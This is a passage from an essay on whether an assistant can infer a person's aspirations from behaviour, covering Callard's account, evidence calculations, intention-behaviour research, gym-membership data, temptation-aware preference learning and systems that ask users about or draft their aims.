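| Person | Aspiration | Aspiration in the stricter sense | Striving | Desired behaviour |
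|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to become a runner and has never run | Yes | Probably not yet | No | Yes |
| Smokes and has tried to quit three times | Yes | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Takes a music class in order to come to love music | Yes, at first | Yes | Not from the class alone | Yes |
| Would like to know Greek but would not study if given the time | No | No | No | Only if he says he wants to study |
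| Buys running shoes to impress a friend | No | Not to be a runner | Not from one purchase | Only if she says she wants to run |

The would-be runner has the clearest aspiration of the five, provided she endorses the aim. Whether she could be an aspirant in Callard's sense depends partly on why she wants to run. If she wants more energy, running would be self-cultivation. If she suspects there is something good about running that she can't yet see, she could become an aspirant by working to find out what it is.

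That work might begin before her first run. Thomason explains in *Aspiration* that, on Callard's account, people who are thinking of becoming parents imagine what it would be like, try to learn about it and watch how children behave. The decision to go ahead comes in the middle of a longer process. A woman who watches the runners in the park and tries to understand what they enjoy may already have begun that work.

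The smoker wants to stop and has done so for a few weeks at a time. His aim governed his actions in those weeks but has barely governed his life as a whole. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he wants his desire to stop to prevail over his desire to smoke. Callard describes overcoming weakness of will as living up to values one already has. If the smoker wants to quit for the sake of his health, which he already values, he isn't an aspirant in her sense, however hard he tries.

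If he tried to quit smoking three times in twenty years, that probably wouldn't amount to a striving, since little of what he did would have been directed at quitting. Three attempts in one winter might, especially if he also joined a support group, chewed nicotine gum and stayed away from the pub.

The music student wants to love music, and she goes to class and does the assigned listening. If she hardly ever listens otherwise, her aim still has little effect on her life, and she has an aspiration in both senses. Callard also describes Bill, who takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys an annual subscription to the symphony, although this takes time and money from his other projects. Callard counts him as an aspirant because he doesn't yet appreciate the value of music. In the broader sense he no longer has an aspiration, because coming to love music is now a long-term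 goal he is pursuing, and perhaps a striving too.

The man who would like to know Greek does nothing about it, and would still do nothing if he had a free year. He would presumably be happy to know Greek if it took no work, so he has a wish. The smoker has also missed chances, but he sees each relapse as a failure, whereas this man wouldn't think he had wasted his year. If he would be ashamed of wasting it, he might have an aspiration after all.

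His statement is about knowing Greek, which isn't a behaviour. But if a support agent asked whether he wanted to study and he said yes out of politeness, studying would become his desired behaviour. The agent might then send him reminders to do something he doesn't intend to do.

The woman with the new shoes wants her friend to admire her. She is already pursuing that goal, because buying the shoes was a step towards it, and she does not aim to run. If she also chose her car and books to impress people, winning admiration might be one of her strivings. She could mislead a support agent by saying she wants to run, perhaps because her friend is listening.

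Callard might see the woman's purchase as more than a way to get something she already wants. A referee suggested that buying a flashy car could be a straightforward means to the respect of one's peers. Callard was inclined to disagree, because people would be uncomfortable saying they were trying to buy respect, unless they wanted it for some further purpose such as a political campaign. The woman may therefore be trying, in a confused way, to become someone her friend would admire. She still wouldn't be an aspiring runner unless she began to care about running. An observer who saw only what the two women had bought would probably think she was the one who wanted to run.

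## Why present behaviour does not reveal an aspiration

The would-be runner spends her evenings much as she would if she had no interest in running. That makes her aim hard to infer, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. A person's actions are evidence for a hypothesis about her only if they are more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals.
2. An aspiration barely changes what she does at present.
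3. Her actions are therefore about equally probable whether or not she has the aspiration. The likelihood ratio stays near 1, and the observer's prior decides the answer.
4. If the aspiration does have a faint effect, the observer takes it for a weak desire. He takes her lapses for noise, or for what she really prefers.
5. A system that learns her reward function in this way then helps her to get whatever best explained her past behaviour.

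The argument is mostly right about the runner, but it is much less convincing about people who have tried and failed, or who pay for things they hardly use.

### How much evidence a faint aim provides

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how slowly evidence of an aspiration can build up.

A woman makes a series of separate one-step choices. Without the aspiration, she values action a at Q(a). With it, she values the action at Q(a) + wU(a), where U(a) is how well the action serves the aspiration and w is how much weight the aspiration has in her choices now. She is Boltzmann-rational in both cases. We can set the zero point of U so that it averages 0 over the choices she would make without the aspiration.

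The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one choice is then

log [P(a | aspiration) / P(a | no aspiration)] = βwU(a) − log E[exp(βwU)]

where E is the average over the choices she would make without the aspiration. If w is small, the last term is about (βw)²Var(U)/2, where Var(U) is the variance of U over those same choices. A woman who has the aspiration chooses actions that serve it slightly more often, which raises the average of U from 0 to about βwVar(U). The average evidence per choice is therefore about

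(βw)²Var(U) − (βw)²Var(U)/2 = (βw)²Var(U)/2

Because w is squared, an aim with a tenth of the weight provides only a hundredth of the evidence.

Suppose she either runs or watches television each evening, and would choose each half the time if she had no aim to run. β is 1, and U is 1 for running and −1 for television, so Var(U) is 1. The table shows how many evenings, on average, an observer who starts with even odds would need to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she has the aim. The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor when w is large.

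| Weight of the aim (w) | Evenings on which she runs | Evenings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 600 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 60,000 |

On average, an ordinary goal shows up in just over a week. An aspiration with a weight of 0.1 takes more than a year and a half, and one with a weight of 0.01 takes over 160 years. With a weight of 0.1, about one record in nine would still favour "no aspiration" by chance after 600 evenings.

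Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the observer knows that she would run exactly half the time without the aspiration. Someone who has no aspiration but enjoys running slightly more than television would also run on 55% of evenings. Watching for longer would measure the 55% more precisely but would not show whether she had the aspiration.

The would-be runner's aspiration is even harder to detect, because she never runs. If she would run on only one evening in 1,000 without the aspiration, an observer would need well over 100,000 evenings to detect a weight of 0.1. After 1,000 evenings without a run, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8, so the observer is slightly less inclined to believe she has the aspiration, even though she does.

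### Why more levels don't solve the problem

An aspiration belongs near the top of a means-end hierarchy, so a model with more levels might seem better able to find it. But in such a model the aspiration can affect her actions only by changing the goals and subgoals below it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain of this kind:

I(aspiration; actions) ≤ I(aspiration; lower goals)

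Here I is mutual information, the average amount we learn about one thing by knowing another. The theorem means that an observer can't learn more about her aspiration from her actions than he could from seeing her lower goals directly.

Suppose the aspiration raises the chance that she wants exercise on a given day from 10% to 11%. Even if the observer knew that she wanted exercise today, the likelihood ratio would be just 1.1. But he only sees her take the stairs, which she might do because the lift is slow, so the ratio is even lower.

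A hierarchy can still help the observer use the evidence he has. If a woman takes the stairs, reads about marathons and walks home through the park where people run, a model with an aspiration at the top can combine these signs, while a model without higher goals would explain each one separately. Fifty independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would give a combined ratio of about 117. But the signs may share a cause, such as a new boyfriend who runs, and then the observer has far less evidence than he thinks.

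The theorem also leaves out any behaviour that doesn't result from her plans. If she looks wistfully at passing runners, her expression may reveal more about her aspiration than fifty trips up the stairs do, but a model of planning doesn't represent it.

### How far intentions change behaviour

The weights of 0.1 and 0.01 were arbitrary, so it matters how much people's aims affect their behaviour in practice. Most of the research is about intentions, which usually influence behaviour more than aspirations do.

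*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If behaviour follows a normal curve in both groups, a treated person would do more of the intended behaviour than a person in the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatments had no effect.

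By the formula above, this shift of 0.36 standard deviations provides 0.36²/2, or about 0.065, units of evidence per measurement, so an observer would need about 46 independent measurements to reach odds of 20 to 1. That is much easier than detecting an aim with a weight of 0.1. But the experiments compared people with stronger and weaker intentions, not people with and without an aim, and an aspiration may never have become an intention.

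Studies that only measure intentions and later behaviour find a closer connection. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, but warns that a correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if intentions did. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies, so intentions account for about 17% of the differences in how much people exercise. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives a range of 18% to 23% for behaviour in general, and points out that nearly all the studies asked about specific behaviour, such as exercising five times a week, rather than broader goals. Many aspirations are broad, so these figures probably overstate how closely aspirations are connected to behaviour.

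According to Sheeran and Webb, the gap between intention and behaviour comes mainly from people who intend to act but don't, whom they call "inclined abstainers", and much less from people who act without intending to. Exercising is therefore good evidence that someone intends to exercise, but not exercising is fairly weak evidence that they don't.

A rough calculation shows how weakly inactivity counts as evidence against an intention to exercise. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. Even if nobody is ever active without intending to be, a person's inactivity lowers the odds that she intended to be active to 0.46 times their previous value. An observer who started at 50% should therefore still think there is a 32% chance that she meant to exercise. In *From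 Intention to Enactment*, which followed Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly didn't report doing so. With a failure rate of exactly one third, the same observer should think there is a 25% chance that she meant to exercise.

So the third step of the argument needs a correction for intentions, because the likelihood ratio isn't close to 1. But an observer still goes much too far in concluding that someone wants nothing because she does nothing.

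Some reasons for inaction have little to do with how much people want something. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which, after a delay of only five seconds, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended. When their attention was divided, 24% forgot. Other people miss a brief opportunity, or never take the steps that would make the action possible. Someone may strongly intend to use a condom, for example, but not have bought one.

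Sheeran and Webb conclude that the best predictor of whether people will act on an intention is its stability over time. Some stable intentions predicted behaviour six years later. Intentions that come and go are harder to infer from actions because people act on them least, even though they may be sincere each time they hold them.

### What other people's histories add

If the prior determines the answer, the observer could look for a better prior. He may have records of thousands of people who once lived much as the would-be runner does now. If 10% of them took up running within five years, he could use 10% as his prior instead of guessing.

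This is reasonable and doesn't conflict with the first step of the argument. Her own actions still don't favour the aspiration. The information comes from other people's later actions, which she hasn't had time to match.

But the records have the same gap as her own behaviour, because they show who eventually ran and not who wanted to. If nearly half of those who intend to exercise don't follow through, a count of new runners misses a large share of the people who had the aim, along with everyone whose aspiration never became an intention. The count also includes people who took up running for reasons they didn't have five years earlier, such as a doctor's warning. We can know how many people had the aspiration only if someone asked them.

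A pattern across a group may not describe any one member of it. Jekauc and colleagues explain that group results apply to individuals only if the process is "ergodic", meaning that differences between people at one time match changes within one person over time. Most psychological processes do not meet this condition. People who intend more strongly to exercise tend to be more active, but one woman may go to the gym out of habit in weeks when she hardly cares about exercise, and miss it because her child is ill in weeks when she cares a great deal.

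These changes within a person are large. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which day-to-day changes within people accounted for about half of the variation in their intentions to be active and over three quarters of the variation in what they did each day. An observer who learned from the group what a quiet week usually means could easily misread hers.

A prior also cannot distinguish her from people with the same record. If 10% of women who live as she does want to run, an assistant has to assign the same 10% chance of wanting to run to her and to the contented neighbour who watches the same programmes, so it can only send running tips to both or to neither.

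### Unused memberships and failed attempts

By definition, an aspiration barely changes the conduct a person aims at, but it can change her other behaviour. For example, someone who aspires to exercise can fail to do so and still pay for a gym membership every month.

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied three years of billing records and daily attendance for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, members could pay a flat monthly fee of $70 or more, or buy a pass at $10 a visit, so the flat fee saved money only for those who went at least seven times a month. Members who paid over $70 without a subsidy went 4.3 times a month on average, which cost them more than $17 a visit, and 80% of them would have paid less with passes. They each gave up about $600 in savings over the whole membership.

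An observer who saw only gym members' attendance would conclude that they had a modest liking for exercise. DellaVigna and Malmendier say that someone who saw only the contracts, and assumed that members had realistic expectations, would wrongly conclude that monthly members went at least twice a week. The two records together show that many people pay as if they will go twice a week and then go once. Such a mismatch is about as close as behaviour comes to showing an aspiration.

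A member's choice of a flat-fee contract still has other explanations. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour the view that members overestimate their future self-control or efficiency. But some may know their self-control is weak and choose a flat fee so that each visit costs nothing extra, and others may dislike paying every time. Persuasion by the club's staff could also account for most of the findings, in which case the contract would show only that the member found it hard to refuse.

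The best evidence that people overestimate how often they will exercise compares one group's forecasts with another group's attendance. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and those who belonged to a health club expected, on average, to go 9.5 times in the next month. Club records for other members showed an average of 4.17 visits a month. The gap suggests overestimation, but it doesn't show that any individual member misjudged her own future attendance.

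The same survey gives a rough idea of how strongly a contract suggests that someone hopes to exercise more than she does. Asked to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, 18 of the 48 respondents still chose the $70 contract over passes, so people who expect few visits may choose the flat fee 37.5% of the time. If everyone who hoped to exercise more chose the contract, they would be only about 2.7 times as likely to choose it as people content with one visit a week. The true ratio may be higher, since some of the 18 may have wanted the flat fee to push them into going. DellaVigna and Malmendier also advise caution about answers to hypothetical questions. A contract is, however, strong evidence that someone has at least some interest in exercise, because a person with none has little reason to join.

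Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Some probably still hoped to go back and others had forgotten they were paying, but the records look the same in both cases.

Failed attempts can be stronger evidence of an aspiration than contracts. If a smoker who is happy to smoke throws his cigarettes away in one winter out of 50, perhaps to please his wife, and a smoker who wants to stop does so in one winter out of two, then seeing it happen once gives a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of wanting to stop. That is more evidence than an observer would get, on average, from 600 evenings of watching someone with a faint aim to run. Second and third attempts add less if his wife asks him every January.

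Internet searches and purchases can be similarly informative because they are rare and have few other explanations, even though they have almost no effect on the person's life. The second step of the argument is therefore wrong about many people with aspirations, though it still holds for those who have never bought, tried or looked up anything. The research on preparation suggests there are many such people.

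### Temptation and detours

With enough data, the observer in the calculation would learn that running has a weight of 0.1 for the woman. He would call this a weak desire, which would correctly describe her present choices. But the weight measures how much an aim influences her, which can be much less than she thinks it should.

An observer can also misread a person when she acts against her own aim. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses this with a model that allows for temptation. In the model, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. This hyperbolic pattern also explains procrastination.

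This can reverse a person's ranking, as in the following invented example. A woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 18 points and a donut at 8, and k is 1. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At her starting point, the discounted value of the café meal is 18/6 = 3 and that of the donut is 8/4 = 2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth its full 8 points and the café meal is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in.

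Evans and colleagues call her naive if she didn't predict this. A sophisticated planner predicts her own later choices. She knows that the direct route will end with a donut, which is worth only 2 to her from where she stands, so she will choose a longer route that avoids the shop, provided it isn't too long. If it adds two steps, the café is still worth 18/8 = 2.25.

The observer reasons backwards from a person's path. The experiments had two identical donut shops, one nearer to the start. A woman who heads for the café but ends up in the farther donut shop has taken a poor route to either kind of food. According to the model, she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not enough more to make her walk past the donut shop.

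In another test, the same person made three trips, choosing a donut twice and once taking the long way round to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the third trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, that can't be distinguished from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply assume that someone prefers what she chooses most often.

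People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the walker's earlier trips. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by one of the two paths. These viewers rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Viewers who had not seen the earlier trips more often suggested that the walker was mistaken about which places were open, or liked one donut shop better than the other. The model ranked the explanations in much the same way, because temptation produces these paths only within a narrow range of values.

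So the fourth step of the argument applies only to observers who don't allow for temptation. An observer who does can recognise a lapse without concluding that the person lacks the goal. The method also applies beyond food. A father who wants to stop shouting may leave the room when he feels himself getting angry, which is a detour around the temptation to shout.

If the woman went to the nearest donut shop every day and regretted it every evening, though, the model would infer that she preferred donuts. It could infer otherwise only if she sometimes set out for the café or went out of her way to avoid the donuts.

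The model also assumes that what she really wants is whatever she would choose if delay made no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs some assumption of this kind about which desires count. This one seems right for donuts, but less obviously right for a man who has worked steadily for 20 years to outdo his brother and wishes he didn't care. He isn't giving in to a last-minute temptation, so the model would infer that he really wants to outdo his brother.

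### Learning from a person who is changing

The woman choosing between the café and the donut shop has fixed preferences, even though her choices waver. An aspirant hopes to change, but most methods for inferring reward functions assume the person being watched stays the same.

A system that learns from her past could then hold her back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a user's current values as V and her assistant's picture of them as M. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ:

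M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The assistant also influences the user, because she relies on it and it acts on its model of her values. At each step, her values V move towards that model M by α(M − V).

In the model, users also adjust their values to suit their surroundings. The following example, again with invented numbers, replaces the surroundings with an aspiration. A woman's values start at 0 on some scale, and she wants to reach 1. On her own she would cover a tenth of the remaining distance each week, and would be 90% of the way there after 22 weeks. If she uses an assistant with α at 0.1 that never updates its picture of her, its pull balances her own efforts at 0.5, and she stops there. If the assistant updates with λ at 0.1, she does get to 1, but takes 51 weeks to cover the same 90%.

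Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend systems that adapt. Their results come from equations and simulations, so they don't show how strongly real assistants influence their users. Such influence is plausible, because a randomised experiment they cite found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue.

An assistant with a high λ adapts soon after the user's values change, but it can't anticipate a change she only hopes for. In the simulation, it also receives her values directly. A real system would have to infer them from her choices, and updating faster would make its estimates less reliable. If it learned from one choice a day with λ at 0.1, its estimate would be about as reliable as an average of 19 choices, whereas detecting an aim with a weight of 0.1 took 600. A system that updates slowly enough to detect such a faint aim will be slow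 to follow changes in her values.

How often a user uses an assistant doesn't show whether it serves her aspiration. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant most when its picture of them matches their current values. They warn of "trust traps", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant that agrees with her even though both are poorly matched to her circumstances. She could use an assistant often even if it helped her stay as she is.

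It can also be hard to tell whether a person is changing at all. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and how much they used to drink. The analysis covered 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

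On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features favoured different answers. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which constant random error wouldn't produce. Models trained to predict people's answers had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

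Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the study went on, while others varied without any clear direction. Those who used fewer features might have thought about the question and decided that only a few things mattered, or they might have become tired of it. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from thinking about the question and ignore those due to fatigue or inattention, but that choices alone don't reveal how or why someone's preferences have changed. They leave open whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither.

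Two weeks of questions about strangers can't show how a person comes to love music over several years. But the same uncertainty would arise early in any such change. If a woman who has never listened to symphonies plays one, she may be starting to change, or she may have picked it at random. A system that ignores occasional departures from her usual behaviour will miss the first signs of most aspirations.

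So the last step of the argument is true of a system that fits one fixed reward function and acts on it, but designers don't have to make an assistant serve whatever explains past behaviour. Chen and colleagues repeat a list by Gabriel of other things it could serve, including the user's instructions, intentions, well-being and values. None of these is the same as the preferences her behaviour reveals, so the assistant would need some other way to learn about them.

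### The runner, the smoker and the man who would like to know Greek

The argument holds almost completely for the woman who wants to become a runner and has never run. She has no membership, no failed attempts and no detours for an observer to learn from. If she watches the runners in the park, that is a small clue, but people watch runners for many reasons, so the observer should keep his estimate close to his prior. A system that treated 1,000 evenings of television as direct evidence of what she wants would instead wrongly infer that she doesn't want to run.

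The argument mostly fails for the smoker who has tried to quit three times. His attempts are strong evidence that he wanted to stop, or at least that someone wanted him to. If he also crosses the road to avoid the tobacconist, an observer who allows for temptation can be fairly confident that the wish is his own. But the observer has to give these rare events enough weight. If each attempt lasted two weeks and he has smoked for 20 years, he smoked on more than 99% of days. A system built only to predict whether he will smoke tomorrow could ignore the attempts and hardly ever be wrong.

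The man who would like to know Greek has no aspiration, so an observer who concludes from his behaviour that he doesn't want to study is right. The same reasoning gave the wrong answer about the runner. Giving them each a free year might not distinguish them, because she might keep meaning to start and never do so, like many people in the exercise studies. Only she would regret it, but that is a difference in how they judge what they did. An assistant that sees only their behaviour has to treat them alike, so unless it asks them, it will either pester him or give up on her.

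## Asking people about their aims, and drafting them together

Asking can distinguish people whose behaviour looks the same. Suppose an assistant asks everyone who watches television in the evenings whether they would like to take up running. Say 90% of the people with that aim answer yes, but so do 30% of the others, out of politeness or because it sounds like a good idea. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a prior of 10% to 25%. The gain is modest, but an observer would need about 220 evenings, on average, to get as much evidence from watching a woman whose aim to run had a weight of 0.1 in her choices.

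When an assistant asks someone whether they have a particular aim, the answer is evidence in the same way as an action, and its strength partly depends on how the assistant asks. A leading question makes more people say yes out of politeness, and an embarrassing one may make people who have the aim deny it.

### Alignment dialogues

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed that behaviour support agents should learn what users want mainly by talking to them. They call a conversation in which the user and the agent try to reach or keep alignment an "alignment dialogue". Alignment here can mean a match between any of these pairs:

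- the agent's support and what the user needs or wants;
- the agent's model of the user and the user's own understanding of herself;
- the user's actual behaviour and her desired behaviour.

Chen and colleagues focus on whether the support matches the user's needs, because they think this covers the other two. A wrong model of the user, for example, leads to the wrong support.

In one example, John gives an agent his exercise schedule and later says he no longer likes it. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so he asks the agent to add swimming and make its suggestions less predictable. A system that observed only skipped sessions might have inferred that he cared less about exercise.

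An agent can also give the right support for the wrong reason. It might cancel a woman's run because it thinks she has lost interest, when she has actually sprained her ankle. The mistake would do no harm until her ankle healed, but then the agent would not suggest runs even though she wanted them.

Chen and colleagues prefer conversation for several reasons besides the lack of data on what a user has yet to do. Users can directly state their goals and values, which are hard to extract from data. The agent can explain its advice in the same terms, which makes its mistakes easier to spot. A user can also say at once when something changes, such as her health or working hours.

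Chen and colleagues also hope that conversation will reduce the risk of manipulation. They cite Marijn Sax, who argues that the techniques health apps use to personalise advice could also steer users towards the company's ends. Manipulation works partly by bypassing a person's decision-making, which a conversation can engage openly. This is the least convincing of their reasons, because people can also manipulate one another by talking. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that persuasive technology could exploit moments when users are emotional.

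An alignment dialogue starts with the immediate problem, such as whether to move today's run to tomorrow. The agent discusses what matters to the user in general only if it needs to.

Chen and colleagues showed scripted dialogues of this kind to two online focus groups with 13 people in total, whose average age was 26. The participants read about six situations in which an agent's support didn't suit a fictional user, and discussed how the agent had handled each one. They wanted the agent to show some sympathy, suggest alternatives and explain its advice. They disliked being reminded of their failures. When an agent proposed a "bland diet" to make up for an unhealthy meal, one participant thought it sounded like a punishment.

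Participants also tended to dislike questions about their values. At the end of one dialogue, the agent asked whether convenience was important to the user too, so that it could record this, and one participant couldn't see the point of the question. This is awkward for the proposal, because learning about values was one of the main reasons for having a conversation. Chen and colleagues don't know whether such questions were too abstract, too personal or badly timed.

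People in the groups often asked, "Why doesn't the system just learn from my behaviours automatically?" Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support. An agent that neither tracks its users nor asks them anything is unlikely to help them well. Participants differed in how much tracking or questioning they would accept.

The focus groups are useful evidence about what annoys people. They can't show that an agent learns people's aims better by asking than by watching, because nobody in the study talked to an agent about their own life.

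### Asking about a lapse

In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent should ask people about their aims, with 234 participants recruited online. In their example, Anna wants to eat less sugar but adds sweets to her online grocery order. An agent that took this as a change of preference would be wrong if she were buying the sweets for her birthday party.

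Each participant told a chatbot one health goal and three situations in which they thought they might not stick to it. The chatbot chose one of the situations at random and asked about it in one of these ways:

- Exploratory: it asked what factors influenced the person's choice, why this was important, what feeling it gave them, and why.
- Focused: it asked open questions about the social side of the situation, its context, and the personal values involved.
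- Structured choice: it asked the focused questions but offered lists of possible answers.

The exploratory version adapts the laddering interview, in which an interviewer keeps asking "why" to get from the features of a situation to their consequences and then to the person's values. It is a practical counterpart to Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions, except that the interviewer asks why someone would fail to do something.

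At the end, the chatbot summarised the person's answers. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating | Exploratory | Focused | Structured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Experience of the conversation (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Pride in one's own efforts (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

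People who picked their answers from lists found the summary less complete. People who answered the exploratory questions enjoyed the conversation less and felt less proud of themselves than those in the focused group, perhaps because "why" can sound like a demand for justification. The type of question had no clear effect on shame or guilt, which depended more on how prone to shame a person was in general. Chen and colleagues suggest an agent could offer a list first, then let people add to it in their own words.

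Asking directly about values did not work especially well. When the chatbot asked the focused group which values contributed to their choice, 51% of people said something new, and 30% of those new answers concerned a value, so only about 15% of the group named a value they hadn't already mentioned. In the exploratory group, "Why is it important to you?" did about as well, at 14%, and the last "why" added another 8%. An agent can apparently learn about people's values without using the word "values", although only 27% of people had anything new to say by the fourth question.

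Other answers concerned things an agent would need to know but might not think to ask about, such as a health condition, an obligation to someone else, or a belief about what is healthy. In behavioural data, all of these could easily look like a lack of interest in the goal.

These results concern the lapses people expected, which may have different causes from the lapses they later had. A man who expects to be too tired to run may instead forget. The high accuracy ratings are also less informative than they seem, because the chatbot filled in a template with the participants' own answers. The ratings show that participants recognised what they had said, but their answers may not have been the real reasons.

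### Letting the system go first

An agent that starts by asking a user about her aims leaves her to do most of the work of describing them. It could instead watch what she does for a while, write down its best guess at her aims, and let her correct the draft.

Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that does this for almost anything a person does on a computer. It turns screenshots, emails and other records into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system can state with certainty that the user has been invited, and may add, with a confidence of 0.4, that he needs to buy or rent a suit. It revises these statements as more records come in, and the user can edit, delete or add to them.

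Eighteen people judged statements that the system had inferred from their email. They rated about 76% of the statements accurate on average, and 100% of those with the highest confidence. Five people then used an assistant based on the system for five days, and two asked to keep it. The statements range from what someone is doing now to what they generally like, but the system doesn't organize them into means and ends. For example, it can record that a man needs a suit and has a wedding to go to without representing that he needs the suit for the wedding.

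Tempo, the system that Sapkota and colleagues built to infer people's strivings, adds this ordering. It has four levels, which their example of someone planning a move can illustrate:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One interaction with the screen | Typing a figure into a spreadsheet |
| Action | Operations with a common intent | Checking whether the family can afford to move |
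| Activity | Recurring actions with a common motive | Planning the move |
| Striving | A lasting pursuit that organises activities | Building a stable home for a growing family |

Tempo takes screenshots, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, transcribes them and lists the operations. The model then divides the operations into actions wherever the person's intent seems to change, regardless of which app they are using. For example, if someone messages a friend about football, searches for news of a player's retirement and reads his biography, Tempo treats this as one action even though it involves three apps.

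Actions from different days can form an activity. The model proposes groups of actions that have similar content or tend to happen together, and checks each group against the activities it has already found. It then drafts strivings from the activities and checks the draft for flaws, such as duplicates or anything a person could finish, which would be a project and not a striving. An action can belong to several activities, and an activity to several strivings.

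Tempo relies on the language model's judgment of which purposes make sense of the person's behaviour. Unlike the methods based on inverse planning, it has no planner to work out how efficiently an action serves a goal.

Screenshots often fit more than one purpose. The person planning a move might want stability for their children, or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. Sapkota and colleagues accept that more data or a better model can't always determine which purpose is right, so they ask the user for information at two points.

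Before Tempo starts watching, the user answers 12 questions about their main roles, a typical weekday, sources of stress, recent changes, and what matters most to them or worries them in areas such as work, relationships and health. The questions don't ask them to list their goals.

Later, the user can review the hierarchy and reword a striving or activity, move an activity to a different striving, merge two items, or remove something. Tempo treats these edits as constraints on everything it infers afterwards. It instructs the model to respect them, and the program blocks any update that would change the user's wording.

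Sapkota, for example, found that Tempo had used messages about ethics approval and the organisation of a paper as evidence that he was trying to raise his professional profile, when he was only doing paperwork. When he removed the activity, Tempo moved the messages to his research and combined two strivings into one.

An edit can go out of date, as John's exercise schedule did. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems ask people to revisit old strivings.

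Tempo's instructions also limit what it can do for people with aspirations. They treat "wants to" as the mark of a wish, and tell the model to describe what the user is actively doing. Every striving has to rest on behaviour that Tempo has observed. If the would-be runner wrote on the form that she wanted to get fit, but nothing on her screen related to running, Tempo shouldn't list running among her strivings. She could reword an existing striving, but none of the four kinds of edit adds a new one. If she spent her evenings reading about marathons on her laptop, Tempo would have some behaviour to base a striving on.

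### A week with 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people through their university, and 14 of them provided enough data. Thirteen of the 14 were students or researchers, and one had founded a startup. Tempo ran on their laptops for seven days, alongside two simpler versions that used the same screenshots. One version lacked the self-description, while the other lacked both the self-description and the hierarchy and inferred strivings directly from what was on the screen.

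Afterwards, the participants rated the strivings from −3 to +3 without knowing which version had produced them. A striving counted as accurate if its accuracy rating was at least 1.

| | Full Tempo | Without self-description | Without self-description or hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strivings per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Strivings rated accurate | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Average rating of single strivings | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
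| Average rating of the whole set | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Set reflects "what matters to me" | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The 80% figure shows that Tempo usually described something the participants did or tried to do. The version without a hierarchy did just as well, so the figure isn't evidence that the hierarchy helped.

The self-description improved the ratings of single strivings by an estimated 0.290 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.026 to 0.571. This estimate adjusts for differences such as how many strivings each version produced. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.10. The benefit was clearest when people rated whether a striving captured something that currently mattered to them. They said this of 87% of strivings with the self-description and 73% without it.

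The hierarchy had no clear effect on the ratings of single strivings, but it improved the ratings of the set as a whole by an estimated 0.721 points (interval 0.099 to 1.343). The largest difference was in "motive", which measured whether the set reflected what mattered to people and not just what they happened to do. The two versions with a hierarchy scored 0.79 and 0.57 on motive, and the version without one scored 0.07.

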